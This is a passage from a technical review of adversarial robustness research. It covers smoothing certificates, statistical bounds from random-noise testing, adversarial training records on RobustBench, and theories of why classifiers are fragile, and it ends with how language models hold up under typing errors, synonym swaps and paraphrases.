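A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, an average of up to ten in 10,000 certificates may claim too large a radius. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier f. An operator who deploys f to avoid the many runs that g needs for each prediction has no guarantee.

The choice of norm further limits what a certificate covers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual Gaussian noise certifies only L2 balls, and that researchers have developed other noise distributions to cover other shapes. Every certificate also implies a weaker one in other norms. For example, an L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph covers all changes of up to 0.5/√150,528 per value. This is about a third of one grey level,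 whereas the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet is four grey levels.

Verifiers can handle changes outside the usual norms if someone can describe them mathematically. In one group of competition tasks, the allowed change was a camera movement. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Most image certificates cover only one image, so a proof that no small change affects the label of one photograph gives no information about the next. The operator can compute a new certificate for each image as it arrives, but it can show only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, because the correct label is then unknown. Networks with few input variables are an exception. In 12 competition tasks, tools had to determine whether a controller with two to six input variables was safe in every state within its operating range, and the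 best tools solved all 12.

Finally, a certified label may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the adversarial example, within which the smoothed classifier keeps returning the same wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only images that the model labels correctly before any change. It does not exclude cases where a permitted change alters the right answer, as with the MNIST digits on which Tramèr and colleagues' certified model disagreed with human raters. The same limits apply to proofs under ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods for neural networks.

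### Counting failures under random noise

Many systems face noise but no attacker, and their operators need to know how often noise will cause a mistake. The tester picks a noise distribution, draws n independent perturbations of an input and counts the failures. If there are none, the 95% upper bound q on the failure rate is the rate at which a run without failures would have a probability of just 5%:

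(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 3,000 draws give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million draws without a failure. If the draws all use one image, the bound applies only to that image. If each uses a new image, the bound applies to the average over images from the same source, which may include a few on which the model fails often. In either case, the bound applies to real noise only if that noise follows the distribution the tester sampled.

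The bound gives no protection against a deliberate attacker, who does not draw at random. In the linear example at the start, the worst perturbation had 55 times the effect of a typical random one of the same size. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that this gap arises under quite general conditions. If an input lies at distance d from a flat boundary, the chance of crossing it with a random perturbation of length at most r shrinks exponentially with the number of input values D. A comparison of volumes gives the limit

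P(failure) ≤ ½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(D/2)

For random perturbations up to twice as long as the shortest harmful one, this is 0.375 with two input values, about 3 in 10 million with 100, and below 10⁻¹⁹¹ with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem requires a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. If the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows, random noise can still reveal the problem. A gap makes the classifier work better in ordinary use, but it also makes random tests less likely to reveal the classifier's weakness.

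Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They took the test images on which a gradient-based attack had succeeded and tried 2,000 random perturbations on each, up to five or ten times as long as the shortest harmful one they had found. An image counted as a failure if any of the 2,000 changed its label:

| Images | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Then fails under noise, up to 5× | Up to 10× |
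|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not measured | 2.5% |

The first two rows are medians over networks that separate two classes. The pattern agrees with the theory, but failures at ten times the length are far more common than they could be with a flat boundary. For CIFAR-10, the formula implies at most one failure in about ten million draws, yet 2,000 draws produced a failure for two fifths of the vulnerable images. This may be because real boundaries bend towards the input, or because the attack missed a closer failure. Training the CIFAR-10 networks with random noise left them about as vulnerable to attack as before, which matches what Goodfellow and colleagues had found on digits. It also made the networks much less accurate.

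Sutton and colleagues also criticise the use of noise to certify robustness, since finding one failure may take exponentially many samples. This is a strong objection to random testing of an ordinary classifier, but a weaker one to randomized smoothing. Smoothing derives a guarantee for g from how often f returns the majority label, so it does not need to find a rare failure of f.

### When attack success reflects the risk from noise

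Safety engineers often use attacks as a cautious substitute for long random tests. If a model is robust to every perturbation within a budget, noise within that budget cannot cause a failure either. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because the perturbations that cause failure may occupy a large region that noise often reaches or a tiny one that it almost never reaches.

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, first compared the two directly on an ordinary image classifier, using up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. Random search still found far fewer failures than attacks did, except at large budgets, where the rates became similar. He then measured how precisely a perturbation has to point in the attack's direction to cause an error. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and r is the size of the attack's perturbation, he draws

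ξ ~ N(κv, I)

and rescales ξ to size r. At κ = 0 this is plain random noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. The share of draws that the model misclassifies is the directional risk.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, three attacks gave very different results:

| Attack | Success rate | Average risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which the risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
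| Rossolini's noise-aware attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

PGD fooled the model on every image, but its perturbations mostly stopped working once they contained a lot of random noise. FGSM had the lowest success rate of the three attacks, but its perturbations tolerated noise far better. The noise-aware attack is designed to find noise-tolerant perturbations, and at each step it averages the gradient over ten noisy versions of the current perturbation. The attacks ranked in the same order on the three other networks he tested. A higher attack success rate therefore does not necessarily mean a higher risk from noise, and the best attack for a security test can be the least informative about noise.

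Rossolini treats κ ≈ 20, the fourth root of the number of input values, as still statistically plausible for noise. This is generous, because under plain noise the component in a given direction has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. A value of 20 would practically never occur, even though for L2 perturbations the push towards v would make up only about 5% of the total length. The 17.8% in the table can therefore be used to compare attacks, but not to estimate how often noise causes errors. Rossolini supports his choice by showing that images with a high risk at small κ also tend to have a high risk under plain noise. But this correlation was already weakening quickly near κ = 20, and he measured it on ImageNet at 16/255, twice the budget in the table.

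The model's confidence helped separate the two kinds of failure. At κ = 5, the model had been unsure about most of the high-risk images before any perturbation. Confident predictions were mostly stable, even where an attack could change them. At κ = 50, many confident predictions also failed. An operator who expects only noise could therefore send low-confidence inputs to a person for review. This would not stop an attacker, who can start from a confidently classified image and keep searching until the model is confident in the wrong label.

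## What the tests find in image classifiers

A strong attack at the usual budget makes an ordinary image classifier mislabel almost every image. The RobustBench leaderboard includes one such model for comparison, a convolutional network with standard training on CIFAR-10. It labels 94.78% of the unchanged test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In Rossolini's experiments on ImageNet, which has larger photographs, PGD with the same budget fooled a ResNet-50 on every image.

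Some published defences do little better. Four models on the leaderboard have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 1.4%. The high robust accuracies come from adversarial training.

### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. If θ stands for the weights of the network f, and there are n training images, the problem is

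min_θ (1/n) · Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on one-step adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used several steps of PGD for the inner maximum. The training program takes a batch of images, holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each image. It then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images. It runs PGD again for the next batch, because perturbations that work against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

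For a linear model, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly, because the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the earlier score of 2a − b − 0.4 and a budget of 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which turns the score of 0.2 at (0.5, 0.4) into −0.1. A model that does not use b, with the score 2a − 0.7, loses only 0.2, so its score of 0.3 at the same point stays positive. Adversarial training therefore favours models that rely on fewer or stronger signals, even if the discarded signals were useful.

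In a deep network, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and training against a weak attack leaves the model vulnerable to stronger ones, as happened with thermometer encoding. Stronger attacks take more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. They also use TRADES, a popular loss that combines the loss on unchanged images with the loss under attack and lets developers set the balance between them.

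### The record on CIFAR-10

The leaderboard entries that set a new record at 8/255, taking the best of each year, show how far this method has come:

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Images from other sources |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Images from other sources |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Images from other sources |
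| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The first row is Madry and colleagues' model and the last is Bartoldson and colleagues' best. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 percentage points in six years, and clean accuracy also rose. Much of the later progress came from training on generated images, which can far outnumber the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, so the models it labels "no extra data" differ greatly in how much data they were trained on.

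The 2024 record still stood in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026. The second entry shows a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured. That entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the record model, which removes small variations in the network's internal values. Testers then used BPDA to get around this operation, and the score fell to 73.10%. The same thing happened with two other models, one of them on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list:

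| Model | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the model scored lower under the adapted attack than it had without the addition. Gradient masking probably caused the apparent gain.

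### The record on ImageNet

The best ImageNet model on RobustBench at a budget of 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. This model also uses MeanSparse, so the CIFAR results are a reason to distrust its lead. A network of the same type without MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 59.6%.

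A model outside the leaderboard has a much higher score. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% at the same perturbation budget and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. They trained a network with a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier robust models, on a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. The run still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, and would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

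Smaller runs by Wang and colleagues suggest that enlarging the network does little by itself. On ImageNet's standard 1.28 million training images, a larger network that needed more than three times the computation raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. On a collection ten times as large, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau at their largest scale, but they tested their own model and used only AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

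### How far more computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict the limit of this approach on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks of the same family, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on synthetic sets of 5 to 100 million images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied pictures of different quality. The team then fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

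where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants estimated from the runs. B and E also depend on image quality. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become.

The formulas were useful within the range of the experiments. They implied that the previous record model was too large for its training set. With the same training computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older 267-million-parameter model.

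Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The record model used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the trend by a factor of about a billion. The forecast also assumes a perfect image generator, which does not exist, and is based on a single family of networks. A better architecture or training method could change the trend.

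The team's human test may explain why the predicted ceiling is below 100%. Of the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong, 727 no longer clearly showed their original class. If people correctly labeled every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

This agreement is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because the share of spoiled images may depend on which model the attack targets. Spoiled images also explain little of the current shortfall. Without the 727 images, the human estimate rises to 96.46%, still 17 points above the record model's score on the same images.

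Progress on the standard benchmarks has since slowed or moved elsewhere. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for the remaining gap.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks fail under attack because they learn patterns that do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. Such patterns can be useful to a classifier in combination even when each one is weak. Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sum of all 10,000 has an average of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

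An attacker who can move each value by 0.06, a small fraction of the noise, turns every average of 0.03 into −0.03. The same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. If each input also has a value that is always 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, the attacker cannot change that value's sign. A classifier that uses only this value therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Ordinary training leads a classifier to rely on the fragile values instead because they give fewer errors on unchanged inputs.

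Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class. This would explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns.

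### The price in clean accuracy

If the most predictive patterns are fragile, a robust model has to give up some of them and will make more mistakes on unchanged images. In the calculation above, its accuracy on those images falls by about five percentage points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* argued in 2018 that this trade-off is inherent, not just a result of poor training.

Bunzel measured the price across all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists. The fairest of his comparisons sets each robust model against an ordinary one with exactly the same architecture:

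| Test | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

These figures may understate how much clean accuracy robust models lose. About a quarter of the robust models on the two L-infinity CIFAR lists had extra training data, and for ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one was available. But the averages include older models, and the best recent ones lose less. The CIFAR-10 record model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, only 1.1 points below that of the leaderboard's ordinary network. This comparison still favors the robust model, which is larger and was trained on 300 million more images.

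Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that robustness and accuracy conflict because of how researchers define robustness, and that a better definition could reconcile them. Their best model on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 89.01% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%, so the conflict remained under the usual test. Other researchers tried to reduce the trade-off in practice. One entry, MixedNUTS, combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. On unchanged images, it is more accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network but still more than four points behind the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5%.

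The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent for data like those in the calculation, where no signal is both robust and nearly perfect, but photographs may not be like that. In the table of records, clean and robust accuracy rose together as training sets grew, so at least part of the trade-off reflected a shortage of data. People also seem to combine the two, although the comparison is inexact because nobody can run a gradient attack on a person.

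### Weakness before any training

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a broad class of convolutional networks with random weights is vulnerable to small perturbations. These networks have not learned any features yet, so fragile features cannot be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. Earlier proofs of this strength covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

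In their setting, the network returns a single number whose sign is the label. The core of the proof needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability when the network is large:

1. The output at the input x is no larger than some constant a, whether positive or negative.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

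Everywhere in that region the gradient then has a length of at least 2C/3. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so the sign flips. With more work, Daniely and Mehalel show that one gradient step is enough with a probability of at least 95%.

The distance is on the order of ‖x‖/√d for an input with d values, which is the typical size of a single value. For a CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5, this gives an L2 length of about 0.5 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The customary L2 budget is also 0.5. A 224 by 224 photograph with similar values gives the same result, although its own L2 length is seven times that of the CIFAR-10 image. Larger inputs therefore need relatively smaller changes, as in the linear example at the start of this reference.

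The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires smooth units, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU. More importantly, it applies only to untrained networks, whose labels mean nothing. It shows that networks are normally vulnerable before training, so training has to remove the vulnerability. The theorem does not rule this out, and the adversarially trained models on the leaderboard have removed part of it.

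### How many images count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this set contains every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. They argue that if the set spreads through almost all of image space, any picture of a dog will be close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

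To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in:

dimension = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th main direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the result is 3. The result for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class gave about 10. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a nonsense string of letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528.

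Across 18 networks with different robust accuracies, the more robust networks had class sets with lower dimensions, and random starting images lay further from those sets. Even in the most robust networks, the class sets had a dimension of about 250. Most samples from these sets still looked like noise, but samples from a few classes with especially low dimensions were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer.

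The method partly produces the correlation, which weakens it as evidence. If a network is fragile, the search needs to change the noise only slightly before the probability passes 0.9. The samples are then almost pure noise, which spreads in nearly every direction, so a high measured dimension may reflect fragility rather than cause it. The fixed threshold also excludes most real photographs of the class for robust networks, which typically give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

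Salvatore and colleagues also use a simplified model in which each class set is a random ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows why dimension could matter but does not by itself explain attacks at the usual budget. A better test would be to train networks to have smaller class sets, without using adversarial examples in training, and see whether they became robust.

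### Do robust models see what people see?

If robust training stops models from relying on patterns that people cannot see, robust models should classify images more like people do. Some evidence supports this. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial images fooled people more easily when the images were made to attack a robust network.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four adversarially trained ImageNet models categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. They mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's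 answer about 86% of the time. The models predicted people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, with each model tested on the pictures made with it.

The average is near chance because of the experiment's design. The two models give opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them matches the person, and the average over all four models has to be 50%. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest, though the experiment could have shown such a difference.

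Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison, which tested 17 robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, these models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models have learned something of what people see, but they fall 14 percentage points short of human agreement on these pictures, which were chosen to be difficult for robust models.

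## What the tests find in language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's brightness can change by as little as 1/255, but there is no such scale between tokens like "summer" and "winter". The smallest possible edit to a sentence changes one character, and an attentive reader can see it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so the idea of an invisible change has no clear counterpart in text.

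Testers can instead count edits, for example with edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. But this number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing four letters turns "a summer's day" into "a winter's day", and inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A good paraphrase of a question may share few characters with the original and still have the same answer.

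Morris and colleagues list four constraints that a text perturbation may have to meet: keeping the meaning, adding no grammatical errors, changing few characters and not looking altered. Which ones matter depends on the use. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, for example, needs correct grammar. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when a classifier has to tell Modern from Early Modern English and the edit replaces "why" with "wherefore".

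### How testers edit text and check the result

| Edit | How testers generate it | What can change the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, or swap two adjacent letters | An error in a number or formula |
| Synonym swaps | Replace a word with one that a program rates as similar | Antonyms and words that are merely related |
| Paraphrase | Have a language model reword the text, or translate it into another language and back | Lost or added details |
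| Reordered options | Shuffle the answers to a multiple-choice question and update the answer key | Options that refer to others, such as "both A and B" |
| Changed formatting | Add spaces, line breaks or quotation marks | Little, unless layout carries meaning, as in program code |
| Changed names and numbers | Fill a template with new values and recompute the answer | Little, but the arithmetic may become harder |

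Templates offer the firmest guarantee that the answer to a changed problem is correct. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level maths problems, has 100 templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), each one treats the names and numbers as variables and includes limits on their values and a step-by-step solution, so a program can compute the correct answer to every new version.

Synonym swaps are much less reliable. Many programs choose substitutes by finding words with similar vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which a word occurs. Antonyms often occur in the same contexts, so the programs pick them too, as *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) notes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common methods and found that a large share of their substitutes were ungrammatical or had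 the wrong meaning. Requiring a minimum similarity did not reliably remove these substitutes.

*perturber* (2026), a software service that generates text edits, uses a separate language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. According to the service, paraphrasing can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so an unchanged score may combine questions that became harder with others that became easier.

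*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually thorough check of the four word-level edits most likely to damage a question. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, for instance because the edit had split the words "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. However, the judges saw each altered question next to its original, so they could recognise a garbled word more easily than a model that sees only the altered version.

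### The synonym attacks of 2018 to 2020

Early attacks on text targeted classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. TextFooler, one of the best known, ranks the words of a review by how much they affect the classifier's output and replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. Against BERT, then one of the best models for text classification, it succeeded on 85% to 95% of inputs in five datasets.

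Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the altered texts kept their original meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and those of a second attack, GeneticAttack, 2.70. In one altered text, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counts as a successful attack, although many readers would agree with the new label. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's outputs had more errors than the originals.

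The team then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same, and added the grammar checker to the search. TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, to between 5% and 15%. TextFooler had seemed stronger than GeneticAttack because the two attacks used different constraints. Under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

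Most of the early successes were therefore probably invalid. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found that raters tended to disagree that the substituted words kept the meaning. But the low success rate under strict constraints does not prove that BERT was robust, because a strict filter also rejects good synonyms. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had people choose the words instead, and the participants produced many swaps that kept the meaning and fooled the classifier.

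### Current models under random edits

Recent studies mostly give a general-purpose model questions with known answers and measure its accuracy before and after an edit. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover school and university subjects, maths and logic. Average accuracy for five of the models was:

| Model | Unchanged | Typing errors | Extra spaces | Quotation marks around the question | Rearranged grammar |
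|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 74.36% | 72.15% | 76.77% | 78.26% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 64.65% | 69.47% | 73.20% | 68.31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 73.99% | 80.06% | 76.89% | 81.04% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 58.92% | 60.92% | 59.76% | 65.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 34.16% | 34.06% | 21.87% | 45.26% |

The default setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of an error, so these perturbations are not small. Quotation marks halved the accuracy of the smallest Llama model, although they change nothing that a reader would care about. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which probably does better with more reasoning than this test allowed. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

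Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used a milder edit that changed one letter in each of 10% of the words. Their four datasets test reading comprehension, everyday physics, the continuation of a text and school-level maths. They used 1,000 questions per dataset for the open-weight models and 100 for OpenAI's. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Unchanged | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
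|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Inserting "um" or "you know" made almost no difference to the open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast with misspellings to how words are split into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling breaks it into rare fragments, which they say distract the model from the rest of the question. However, fragmentation alone is not enough to lower accuracy much. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, simulated scanning errors broke up even more words but hardly lowered accuracy, perhaps because such errors are common in training data.

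Accuracy fell most on maths problems. Swapping letters reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9% on maths, compared with 87.8% to 81.2% on reading comprehension. Some of the loss on maths is not a failure of the model, because the edit also changed numbers. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the new problem is marked wrong. Of the maths problems that the four open-weight models had solved before the swap, they got 77% wrong when the edit changed a number and 33% wrong when it did not. The 33% suggests a real weakness, but the overall fall in accuracy overstates it.

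*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study in French, found smaller losses. Keyboard errors at the highest intensity lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this advantage did not extend equally to the quality of their probabilities. An application that relies on a model's confidence could therefore perform worse even if most of the model's answers stay correct.

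### Changed names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* generated 50 versions of each of 100 maths problems and reported that 25 models did worse on these than on the originals. It concluded that the models did not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all open-weight and mostly small and old by current standards.

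A model that answers 80% of 100 original problems correctly has a standard error of four percentage points, so a fall of a few points may be due to chance. The 50 versions of each problem also tend to be similarly hard, so they are not independent evidence. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8 models.

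The other 12 models may still be sensitive to changed names and numbers, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a small effect. A model can also fail either because it has memorised the original problem or because multiplying larger numbers is harder, and the test did not separate these causes.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in two wordings, and gets eight right each time. If it misses questions 1 and 2 in one wording and questions 3 and 4 in the other, four of its ten answers depend on the wording.

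Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Var(Y) = variance between questions of their average Y + average variance of Y within a question

In the second case this gives 0.16 = 0.06 + 0.10, so differences between wordings account for 62.5% of the variance, compared with none in the first case. The measured share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance. The share also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. A model with only one error among the 20 answers in the example would have a share of 53%.

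If an edit breaks as many answers as it repairs, the average score stays the same. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) therefore sorted 1,000 pairs of maths problems by how the result changed from the original to the new version. Uneven effects can also change comparisons between models. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single type of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

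### Random edits and searched edits

In the ten-question example, the model that misses different questions in each wording has 80% accuracy on each but only 60% robust accuracy across both. The recent studies above do not report robust accuracy. They measure accuracy under edits that a program made at random or by a fixed rule, which estimates how a model copes with careless typing rather than a determined attacker.

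Finding the worst edit is hard. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay the same or change to one of ten synonyms, the sentence has 11²⁰ versions, about 7 × 10²⁰. A gradient gives limited help because it describes the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, while the attack has to jump to another token, where the slope may be different. HotFlip, a 2018 method, still uses the gradient to estimate which replacement will do the most damage. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip's replacements with random ones at the same positions in the text. This is a sensible control because it separates the effect of a well-chosen token from the effect of a vulnerable position.

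### Whether newer models are steadier

Stronger models are less affected by changes in format and wording. Quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 22 percentage points, but those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than two. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that changes in format and wording had little effect on stronger models' scores. Earlier studies had reported losses of over 30% on these problems from reordering the premises.

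Models have made no such clear progress on typing errors. In Romanou and colleagues' test, GPT-5 lost 9.32 points, the same as Llama 3.1 8B, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.28. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost slightly more than the older GPT-4o from wrong keys and slightly less from swapped letters, but these differences are too small to matter with 100 questions per dataset. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested mostly small open-weight models, found no clear link between size and robustness. It also replaced one wrong option in multiple-choice questions with "None of these". This slightly raised most models' scores on most benchmarks but lowered one two-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult science test by about 12%.

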